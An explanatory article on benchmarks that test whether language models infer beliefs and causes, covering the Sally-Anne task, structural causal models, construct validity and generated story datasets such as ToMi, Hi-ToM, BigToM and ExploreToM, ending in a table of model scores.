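# Testing whether language models infer mental states and causes: benchmarks with hidden ground truth

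## What these benchmarks measure and what is hidden

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cover mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A smaller group tests whether models can infer what somebody believes, wants or intends, or what causes what. The correct answers in these benchmarks come from a structured record, such as a log of events in a simulated house or a set of equations. The tested model never receives this record and must infer the answers from a story, a video or a table of data.

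Both kinds of test are older than language models. Most benchmarks about mental states adapt tasks that psychologists wrote for children, according to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025). Benchmarks about causes often draw on a mathematical theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed since the 1990s.

### The Sally-Anne task

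Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use those states to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term in a study of a chimpanzee. They called this system of inferences a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to make predictions. Their definition also includes attributing mental states to oneself, and researchers still disagree about what else the ability includes.

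The best-known test of it comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which simplified a puppet play by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. An experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The correct answer is the basket. As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning.

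The experimenters tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 other preschool children, twice each. Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 preschoolers and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome were right both times, while 16 of the 20 autistic children were wrong both times. Those 16 pointed to where the marble really was, even in the second round, when it was in the experimenter's pocket, so a preference for the box cannot explain their answers. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors concluded that these children did not appreciate the difference between their own knowledge and the doll's.

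A correct answer is evidence that a child is reasoning about beliefs only because Anne moved the marble. If she had left it in the basket, a child who said "the basket" might be thinking about what Sally believes, or might simply know where the marble is and expect Sally to go there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised this point in reply to the chimpanzee study, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes the remedy, which is to ask about a belief that differs from reality. Once the marble is in the box, a child who ignores Sally's belief will say "the box", because Sally wants her marble and that is where it is. Only a child who keeps Sally's view of the situation separate from the real one has a reason to say "the basket". A test built on this principle is called a false-belief task.

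Bloom and German objected to treating the Sally-Anne task as the measure of theory of mind. A child who passes must also follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Theory of mind also covers much more than false beliefs. They cited an experiment in which two-year-olds, an age group that fails the task, asked a parent for help reaching a toy. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put on the shelf.

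### Where the correct answers come from

The child's answer is easy to mark because the experimenter invented Sally, but answers about real people are harder to mark. A man who turns back at his front door may have forgotten his keys, changed his mind, or seen somebody he wants to avoid. His reason is a latent mental state, meaning a belief, desire, intention or emotion that nobody has stated and that an observer must infer from what he says and does.

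Causes present the same difficulty. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) write in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the mechanisms behind a system are generally not observable but leave observable traces in the form of data, an idea they trace back to Locke and Hume. For example, a town's records may show that ice-cream sales and sea rescues rise and fall together, but the records don't include the reason, and several mechanisms could have produced the same figures.

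If the test-maker has to infer the right answer from the same evidence as the tested model, a disagreement between the two may be the test-maker's mistake. The test-maker therefore needs a record of the truth from another source, and the most direct way to get one is to invent the world that the questions are about. Yang and Bareinboim note in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that anyone who knows the full causal model of a system can compute the answer to every causal question about it, but that people rarely know a real system so precisely. A test-maker who invents the system knows its full model because they wrote it. However, their record is authoritative only about the invented world, and even there it includes conventions they chose, such as the rule that a character goes on believing what she last saw.

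A benchmark of this sort has three parts. The hidden ground truth is the structured record from which the correct answers follow. The visible input is the text, images or data that the tested model receives. Then there are the questions, each with a label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Here is a miniature of each kind:

| | A belief | A cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ground truth | Event 1: Priya puts ticket in folder (present: Priya, Tom). Event 2: Priya leaves. Event 3: Tom moves ticket to drawer (present: Tom). Ticket: drawer. Priya's belief: folder. | Heat raises ice-cream sales. Heat raises sea rescues. No arrow between sales and rescues. |
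| Visible input | Priya put the ticket in the folder and went to lunch. Tom moved it to the drawer. Priya came back. | Hot weather makes people buy ice cream and sends them into the sea, where some need rescuing. Nothing else connects sales and rescues. Lifeguards are busiest on days with high sales. |
| Question | Where will Priya look for the ticket? | If the town bans ice cream for a week, should it expect fewer rescues? |
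| Label | In the folder | No |

Both columns have an easy wrong answer. The ticket is in the drawer, and high sales do go with more rescues, so a model that reports only where things are or what goes together will get both questions wrong. Both labels also depend on a detail that is easy to overlook. Nobody could tell whether Priya saw Tom move the ticket without knowing that she went to lunch. Without the sentence "Nothing else connects sales and rescues" in the description of the town, ice cream might affect rescues by some other route. With these details, the answers are identifiable, meaning that the visible input and the stated assumptions together determine them uniquely.

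### Structural causal models and three levels of question

The record in the right-hand column is a rough sketch of a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations and probabilities that say how each is produced by its causes. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four components:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains;
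- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In a structural model, each function has the form *v* ← *f*(*pa*, *u*), where *pa* stands for the direct causes (the "parents") and *u* for the background. The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares structural models with two other foundational frameworks. Structural models suit benchmark makers well because a computer can run them.

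In an example also from Bareinboim and colleagues, someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces only their sum and difference. The dice are the background variables, with a probability of 1/6 for each face, and the two functions are addition and subtraction. The difference is zero whenever the dice match, which has a probability of 1/6. A listener who hears that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is zero, since only a pair of ones adds up to 2. If the announcer instead decides to say "2" whatever the dice show, the function for the sum is replaced in the model with the constant 2 and everything else stays the same. Observing a sum of 2 therefore raises the probability of a zero difference to 1, but setting the sum to 2 leaves it at 1/6, because misreporting the sum doesn't change the dice.

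Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arranges causal questions in three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a shop can learn from its receipts that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The notation for association is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that we observe *x*.

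The next kind of question, intervention, is about what will happen if we act. A shop cannot work out from past sales alone how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales, even if the price was once that high, because customers may have had other reasons for their choices at the time. Pearl writes *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when somebody sets *x* from outside, as the announcer did with the sum.

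The highest level is the counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? A trial with many patients can show how often aspirin works, but nobody can observe what would have happened to me without it. A full structural causal model still gives the question a definite answer, at least as a probability. One keeps the background conditions that fit what actually happened, changes the function for taking aspirin, and recomputes whether the headache goes away.

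A benchmark maker who has the full causal model can therefore label questions at all three levels, including counterfactual ones that no experiment could settle. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes a set of 10,000 questions based on this idea. The makers started with causal graphs (diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect) and formal queries, then translated them into ordinary language.

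The tested model sees only part of what the author knows. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information at one level is almost never enough to answer questions at higher levels. So if a benchmark item gives only correlations and includes a question about an intervention, that question usually has no determinate answer unless the text adds causal assumptions. In the seaside town example, "Nothing else connects sales and rescues" is such an assumption.

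### Four meanings of "hidden"

People may mean any of four things when they call a benchmark's answers hidden. The simplest is that the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question, leaves out the label and the record behind it, just as an ordinary exam leaves out the answers. This prevents the model from copying the answer from the prompt, but doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

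A second meaning of "hidden" is that the answers are absent from the training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and researchers call it contamination when that text includes test items, their answers or their source material. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* that psychological tasks that have been around for decades may well be in the training data. Bloom and German held that success at a false-belief task is informative even though failure may not be. Contamination weakens that argument for language models, which may have read about the tasks, unlike the toddlers and chimpanzees Bloom and German were writing about. Newer material can carry the same risk. Chen and colleagues see it in NegotiationToM, which uses an existing collection of negotiation dialogues, whereas ToMBench's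 items were all written from scratch to avoid it. Causal questions raise a similar problem, because a model may simply remember that smoking causes cancer. Jin's tasks are meant to be independent of such factual knowledge.

A model might also answer correctly by using a shortcut, which is a pattern in the visible input that predicts the label without the inference the question is meant to require. In the Sally-Anne story, the marble's first location is also the right answer, so a model that always names the first location will pass every story with the same plot.

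Premack and Woodruff faced this worry in 1978. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution to his problem. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. The experimenters had put every object into every scene to keep her from merely matching a stick in the photograph to a stick on the screen. But she might still have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, and they said this experiment alone could not decide between that explanation and theirs. Wang and colleagues similarly object that test-takers can solve many tasks written for people by pattern recognition or learned association.

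Finally, an answer can be hidden because the text does not state it but lets a reader infer it. The story about the ticket never mentions what Priya thinks. If it included the sentence "Priya was sure that the ticket was still in the folder", the question would test reading instead. Test-makers can choose which clues to leave out. In BigToM, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, some questions require the model to infer a character's belief from what she perceived. Others leave out what she perceived, so the model must infer the belief from what she did. But test-makers can leave out too much. Pearl's procedure for causal questions reports failure if the assumptions and data do not determine an answer, but a story has no such built-in check.

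A benchmark can have one of these properties without the others. If someone types the 1985 story into a chatbot word for word, the prompt contains neither the label nor any statement of Sally's belief, but the model has very probably seen the story before, and naming the first place still gives the right answer. If a program writes ten thousand new stories with invented names, no model can have trained on them, but the same shortcut works if the plot never varies. A carefully varied set of new stories can still reveal the answer with a stray "she thought". If someone tosses a coin in private and asks how it landed, the answer is in neither the prompt nor any training data, and no pattern predicts it, but the question doesn't test inference because nothing in the text bears on the answer.

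## Deciding what a score is supposed to show

Suppose a model reads the story about Priya's ticket and answers that she will look in the folder. A researcher might take this as evidence that the model can predict where people will look, that it answers as most people would, or that it works out beliefs in the same way as people do. Each claim needs different evidence. A log of who saw what is enough to check the prediction. Testing whether the model answers as people do requires people's answers, which may differ from the log. Comparing the model's answers with a list of correct ones cannot establish how the model reached them.

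The test-maker has to choose the construct, the ability the score should reflect, before deciding what to hide. That choice also determines what counts as a flaw in the benchmark. If most adults answer a question about a story differently from its label, the label is wrong for a benchmark meant to measure human-like answers, but the question may just be hard if the benchmark is meant to measure correct inference.

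### Matching people's answers or their computations

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two different definitions. A person who watches somebody perform an action *A* attributes a mental state *M* to them, and a model given a description of the same action attributes *M*′. Under the first definition, behaviour-matching, the model has theory of mind if *M*′ = *M*. Under the second, computation-matching, it has theory of mind only if its procedure *f*′ for getting from the action to the mental state is the same as the procedure *f* that people use. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a large enough table gives the same answers as a person, but it hasn't learned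 to multiply.

Some researchers use "theory of mind" more narrowly still, to mean that a person has a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions and uses that model to infer an action's likely causes. Psychologists have proposed other explanations of how people infer mental states, for instance that they simulate the decision they would make themselves, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state. Any attempt to show that *f*′ = *f* therefore relies on a disputed account of *f*.

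Evidence that a model matches human behaviour comes from giving people and models the same questions. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring people's performance instead of assuming that it is perfect. In one of their examples, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Several models correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the same models still answered "chocolate", and critics concluded that the models had not been reasoning about what Sam could see. But a later experiment found that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, although the models did worse than the people. The answer that follows from the story's facts can therefore differ from the answer people give, and the test-maker has to decide which of them to score against.

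Evidence for computation-matching has to come from cases where rival procedures give different answers. In AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, a model may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a figure that can pass through a hole in a barrier. If the model has learned only that figures use bridges, that rule won't help it predict what the figure will do. Researchers can also look inside a model for states that correspond to a character's beliefs, but they must first decide what would count as such a state.

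Hu and colleagues prefer the second definition, because theory of mind supports so many behaviours that nobody could test them all. Their case is strong for scientific questions, but a company checking whether a product will misread its customers has more reason to care about the answers themselves. Marking answers against a hidden record shows only whether they are correct, which does not directly establish either kind of match. The results are evidence about computation to the extent that the questions separate the procedure of interest from others that would also give correct answers.

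### Three accounts of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence. Face validity means that the test looks right at first sight, and content validity means that its questions cover all the important parts of the ability. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity means that they don't correlate with scores on tests of unrelated ones. Criterion validity means that scores agree with some outcome outside the test, such as how well a model handles real conversations.

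Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what such evidence must establish. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts and asks which suits language models.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the most demanding account. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, whereas most earlier work studied correlations. To validate a belief benchmark this way, a researcher might identify the internal states that represent Priya's belief and show that altering them changes the model's answer in the expected way. On this account, a model is using a shortcut when something other than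 the attribute causes its score.

Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask at present. Researchers studying the insides of language models have found mechanisms for narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring such capabilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too strict, since the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do. Another defence is to equate the capability with the behaviour. But then it can't play the causal role that Borsboom and colleagues require, because a model's success on belief questions does not cause its success on reasoning questions. Freiesleben's argument depends partly on the state of research, and better tools for examining models would weaken it.

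Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 that the interpretation of a score is what needs validating, an account Michael Kane later refined. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane recommends writing out every inference and assumption between the test-taker's responses and the conclusion, then judging whether the argument is complete and plausible. Suppose a company wants to use a model as a tutor because the model scored 90% on stories about hidden objects. The company assumes that the model would do as well on new stories, that it succeeds by inferring beliefs, and that a model that can infer a story character's beliefs can also infer those of a confused pupil. The company might have good evidence for the first assumption and none for the last.

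Freiesleben objects that this procedure offers little help in saying what theory of mind is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a further foundation, and Freiesleben finds it in the oldest of the three accounts, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They define a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of lawful relations that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Researchers test a measure by checking whether its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

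Freiesleben turns this into a four-step procedure. Researchers set out the network, build and check benchmarks for the narrow tasks in it, test whether scores correlate as the network predicts, and revise the benchmarks or the network if they don't. The worked example is reasoning, for which psychologists have a well-supported network that predicts, among other things, that good reasoners also have good working memory. For a belief benchmark, a network might predict that models rank in much the same order on two independently written sets of false-belief stories, and that models that do well on them can also report who was in the room.

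Borsboom and colleagues had already objected that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone, and that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, while running another benchmark on the same model is easy. Freiesleben also argues that if a real causal structure produces the scores, it will produce correlations too, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary, though not sufficient. A bad fit is also ambiguous, since the fault may lie in the benchmark, the theory or both, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

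Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together. Two belief benchmarks could therefore correlate strongly without measuring anything specific to beliefs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the standard statistical method for extracting abilities from test scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. A test-maker who cites correlations between benchmarks should at least show that they remain after correcting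 for size.

### A prediction that failed

Theory of mind also lacks an established network like the one Freiesleben can rely on for reasoning. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) point out in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that, even in people, false-belief tasks have shown limited agreement with other measures and limited power to predict behaviour. They instead examined whether abilities appear in a sensible order during training and whether models still succeed after small changes of wording.

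The researchers used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object that another character, say Dave, will later want. Dave sees the move in some passages and misses it in others. The last sentence is about where Dave "thinks" the object is in one version and where he "looks for" it in the other, and it breaks off before naming a place. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the old place and the new one. They repeated this on copies of two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, saved at different points in training.

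As expected, models generally learned to report plain facts, such as where the object was at the end, earlier and more accurately than they learned to answer according to a false belief. The effect of wording was unexpected. At the end of the first and longest stage of training, only the two larger Olmo2 models did better than chance when Dave had missed the move, and only if the sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for" they did worse than chance. "Thinks" also made models more likely to choose the old place when Dave had watched the move and knew where the object was.

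On a benchmark with only false-belief stories and "thinks" in every question, these models would have appeared to follow Dave's belief, even though much of their success came from reacting to that verb. Later training markedly improved the largest model's answers to the "looks for" version. That model has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so we can't assume the result holds for the strongest systems. Tests of those systems can still use the same control, which is to include stories in which the character knows the truth and ask about them in the same words.

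### Tests borrowed from children

Some critics think that researchers should not carry over tasks written for children to language models at all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot was dead. Researchers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population. They try the questions on a sample of people, examine how the answers vary together, and keep the questions that reflect the trait. In the simplest version, a person's score on question *i* is

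*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the trait shows in the answer, *α*ᵢ is a baseline and *ε*ᵢ is noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If *λ*ᵢ is large for children and close to zero for language models, a model's high score is no evidence of the trait. The trait itself may also be a poor description of models, since psychologists developed it to explain people.

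Some evidence suggests that human tests transfer badly to language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it. But these tests measure attitudes and have no correct answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about false-belief tasks.

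The children's tasks rest on assumptions that may not hold for language models. A child watches the puppets, whereas a model reads a description, and Hu and colleagues note that readers expect whatever a writer mentions to matter. If a story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may suspect that she will have to rely on the label. Psychologists also assume that a child reasons consistently from one question to the next. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that current models do. A test that works for children can also fail for a machine built differently. Children who see a red dot on their forehead in a mirror and reach for their own forehead probably recognise themselves. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The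 robot would pass, but we would learn nothing from this about whether the test works for children.

The labels in a hidden-record benchmark are still correct under this criticism, since the right answer about Priya's belief is the folder whether a child, an adult or a program is answering. But the criticism does undermine using the score to compare a model with humans. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. That score measures performance on those tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-4 understood other people as well as a six-year-old does, because a child who scores 75% also tends to have many other abilities that nobody had checked for in the model.

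Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for AI systems. Freiesleben would start with human psychology, because readers will take "theory of mind" in its human sense anyway, but accepts that the network of relations for models may differ. In practice, both positions require test-makers to check whether every relation psychologists have established for people also holds for models.

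### Deciding whether to consider another mind

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide a theory-of-mind task into two steps. The first is deciding whether somebody's mental state matters and how many layers of it to consider, and the second is making the right inference. "Where is the ticket?" requires no layers, "Where does Priya think it is?" requires one, and "Where does Tom think that Priya will look?" requires two. The usual question format leaves out the first step, and Wagner and colleagues argue that benchmarks neglect it and concentrate on the inference.

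The wording of these questions reveals how many layers to consider, so a model can answer all three correctly without having to decide for itself whether anyone's beliefs matter.

A test of the first step would need situations that don't mention beliefs. For example, Priya might write to an assistant program that has a record of Tom moving the ticket: "I'm leaving for the station. Anything I should do first?" A helpful reply would mention the drawer, but the reminder would be unnecessary if she had watched Tom move the ticket. The hidden record for such an item has to include both Priya's belief and whether it changes the right reply. Such a test is closer to what the 2024 position paper calls functional theory of mind (choosing suitable actions in response to another agent) than to literal theory of mind (predicting what the agent will do).

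A test-maker who uses only direct questions can still defend a narrower claim. Suppose the claim is: "When asked, models with high scores on these stories can infer where a character believes an object to be from what the character has seen." The words "when asked" leave out the decision that Wagner and colleagues describe, and the claim does not imply that models make the inference as people do. Kane's method breaks it into parts that evidence can support or defeat:

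| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct. | Careful readers who see only the story arrive at the belief in the hidden record. | Readers find another answer that the story allows equally well. |
| Models use what the character saw. | In pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character sees the move, the models' answers change accordingly. | Models name the old place in both stories. |
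| Success does not depend on one phrase. | Accuracy is similar with "thinks" and "looks for". | "Thinks" draws models to the old place even when the character watched the move. |
| The score reflects more than general ability. | After a correction for model size, scores agree better with a separately written belief test than with an arithmetic test. | The agreement with the other belief test disappears after the correction. |
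| The result extends to other stories of this kind. | Models do as well on new plots, objects and settings. | Accuracy falls sharply when the plot changes but the inference stays the same. |

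## Generating stories whose characters' beliefs are known

A program can track what every character in a story believes by simulating the events. It keeps a world state, which is a list of where everything and everyone is, and a separate list of what each character believes. Every event changes the world state, but it changes a character's list only if that character perceives the event. When the story ends, the program can look up where any character thinks an object is. It prints the events as sentences and withholds the lists as the hidden ground truth.

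### The update rule

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, treat each event as a function that turns one state of the story into the next. In simpler notation than theirs, write *w*(*x*) for the true value of a fact *x*, such as the location of a key, and *b*ᵢ(*x*) for the value that character *i* believes it has. If an event *e* changes *x* to *v*, and *W*(*e*) is the set of characters who witness it, then

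*w*′(*x*) = *v*

*b*′ᵢ(*x*) = *v* if *i* ∈ *W*(*e*); otherwise *b*′ᵢ(*x*) = *b*ᵢ(*x*)

The prime marks the value after the event. The "otherwise" case follows the convention that a character who misses an event keeps their previous beliefs.

Beliefs about beliefs need a further list. Write *b*ᵢⱼ(*x*) for what *i* thinks *j* believes, and *W*ᵢ(*e*) for the people whom *i* takes to have witnessed the event. Then

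*b*′ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *v* if *i* ∈ *W*(*e*) and *j* ∈ *W*ᵢ(*e*); otherwise *b*′ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *b*ᵢⱼ(*x*)

If witnesses always know about each other, *W*ᵢ(*e*) is the same as *W*(*e*) for all of them, and earlier story generators assumed this. Sclar and colleagues added secret witnesses, such as somebody watching through a security camera, and people who miss an event because they are looking at their phones. The two sets then differ, as in this story about a key:

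| Event | Key | Ann believes | Ben believes | Ann thinks Ben believes | Ben thinks Ann believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the drawer. Ann and Ben are both there. | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Ann leaves. | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Ben moves the key to the box. | box | drawer | box | drawer | drawer |
| Ben moves the key to the shelf. Ann, unseen, watches him. | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf | drawer |

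At the end, Ann and Ben both know where the key is, but Ben still expects Ann to look in the drawer, because she is in *W*(*e*) for the last event but not in *W*_Ben(*e*). A program with only one list of witnesses would record that Ben thinks Ann believes the key is on the shelf, and would mark the correct answer, "drawer", as wrong.

The same pattern extends to more deeply nested beliefs, but the number of lists grows quickly. With five characters, there are 120 ways to assign different people to A, B, C and D in "A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks the key is in the drawer". A program can easily track them all, but a person writing labels by hand would soon make mistakes.

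### Fixed templates

ToMi, a 2019 collection of stories, stays close to the Sally-Anne plot. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, by Le, Boureau and Nickel, gives pseudocode for generating the stories. The program picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters. Both characters enter, and a sentence places the object in the first container. In the shortest stories, one character then moves the object and the other leaves, in random order, so the one who leaves does not always see the move. Longer stories add a second change of room, such as a return. The program also adds distractions, such as a third character who comes and goes or a remark that somebody hates one of the objects.

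While the program writes a story, a component called an oracle tracks every character's beliefs. It sorts each story into one of three types: true belief, false belief, and second-order false belief, in which one character is wrong about what another believes. The program discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of each type. Balancing matters because random events seldom give a character a false belief. When Sclar and colleagues generated random stories from the same three moves (entering, leaving and moving an object), only 5 to 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from the true state of the world.

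ToMi's questions cover characters' first- and second-order beliefs, both true and false, as well as the object's real location and its original one. The program generates as many stories of each type as the researcher requests. The stories can differ in names, objects, places and the order of a few events, but in little else. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that their sentences follow six patterns with set phrasing. It also corrected some ambiguous locations and wrong labels in the dataset.

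*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also generates stories from templates, but its questions go up to fourth-order beliefs. Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In each chapter the characters enter a room, take turns to move an object or leave it alone, and go out one by one. In half of the stories, some characters then make false claims about where the object is, either to everybody or to one person in private. The hidden record is a dictionary of beliefs at every order. The program asks five questions about each story, from "Where is the carrot really?" to "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?" Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing succeeds about 6.7% of the time, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. *HI-TOM* does not state the total number of questions, but the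 amount of text given to each model implies about 600.

Once characters can lie, the program needs a rule for whom they believe. In Hi-ToM, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, because the speaker may have seen more. In the carrot story, William leaves first, Charlotte leaves later, and Hannah leaves last, after putting the carrot in a red basket. Charlotte announces that the carrot is in a green envelope, and Hannah tells Charlotte privately that it is in a blue container. Under the rule, William believes Charlotte and Charlotte believes Hannah, and only Hannah knows where the carrot is.

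Few readers would guess this rule, particularly as the prompt warns that the characters tend to lie. He et al. print it with every story, along with their other assumptions about who perceives what, so that the answers can be determined. Printing the rule also changes what the test measures, because a model can do well partly by applying an unfamiliar rule it has just read, which is a narrower skill than working out whom people would trust.

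### Templates filled in by a language model

Stories built from a list of rooms and containers are dull. For the benchmark BigToM, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023, *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*) fixed only the causal structure and had GPT-4 write the content, one sentence for each slot in a template. The slots are the parts of a small causal graph: the situation, what the character wants, what she perceives, what she therefore believes, an event that changes the world, whether she notices it, and what she does in either case.

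GPT-4 writes the sentences that fill the slots in a story template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A program then assembles a test item by choosing which sentences to include. The label for Noor's belief is "almond milk" if the program includes the sentence in which she sees the swap, and "oat milk" if it includes the one in which she doesn't notice. The tested model never sees the completed template, which contains the unused sentences and the answer for each version. Because the label depends on which sentences are included, and no program tracks beliefs, it is right only if GPT-4 wrote sentences that fit their slots.

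Gandhi and colleagues filled in 200 templates and made 25 versions of each, for 5,000 items in total. Subjects range from coffee to pearl diving. The versions differ in what the text reveals, so a researcher can test one link of the graph at a time. Some versions state the character's initial belief outright. Others serve as controls and replace the important event with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play while Noor is making the drink.

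The versions also change the direction of the inference. A forward question goes from what Noor saw to what she believes or will do, and a backward question from what she did to what she believes. Because a backward question leaves open whether she saw the swap, the model has to weigh both possibilities:

*P*(belief | action, desire) ∝ *P*(action | belief, desire) × Σ *P*(belief | percept) *P*(percept)

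where the sum runs over seeing and not seeing the swap. People found this difficult too. Their answers matched the label 82% of the time when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. The hidden record has a definite answer to these questions, but the visible input only makes that answer more likely than the other one.

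GPT-4 was tested on items it had written, which may look circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a plausible next step is easier than inferring a missing one. As a check, they had Claude 2 write a second set of items. GPT-4 scored about as well on these as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. A model is therefore unlikely to gain a large advantage from having written the items, though habits that language models share could still affect the scores.

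### Searching for stories that models fail

ExploreToM, built by Sclar and colleagues, combines a belief tracker with a much larger choice of events. Characters can enter and leave rooms, move objects between containers or rooms, alter an object, talk in private and make public announcements. Each event has preconditions (nobody can enter a room they are already in) and hand-written updates to the world and to first- and second-order beliefs. Many events can share one set of updates. For example, the same code handles peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate, because both visibly change the apple. A language model supplies the setting, the names and plausible objects, but is not used to work out the answers.

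Because most random stories mislead nobody, the program searches for difficult ones. It uses A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial solution first. Each partial story *s* receives a score

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

and lower is better. The term *g*(*s*) is the accuracy of a chosen language model on questions about the story so far. The term *h*(*s*) is smaller if random continuations of the story tend to meet the researcher's requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. The program adds three events at a time, up to a total of 15, and tests at most 50 partial stories per search.

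Sclar and colleagues ran the search against three models in December 2024. These are now old models, and the results are a record of that time:

| Model | Lowest of 18 groups of stories | Sample of all belief questions | Questions whose answer depends on the character | Questions with the same answer for every character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 57% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 61% | 58% | 37% |
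| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 30% | 45% | 26% |

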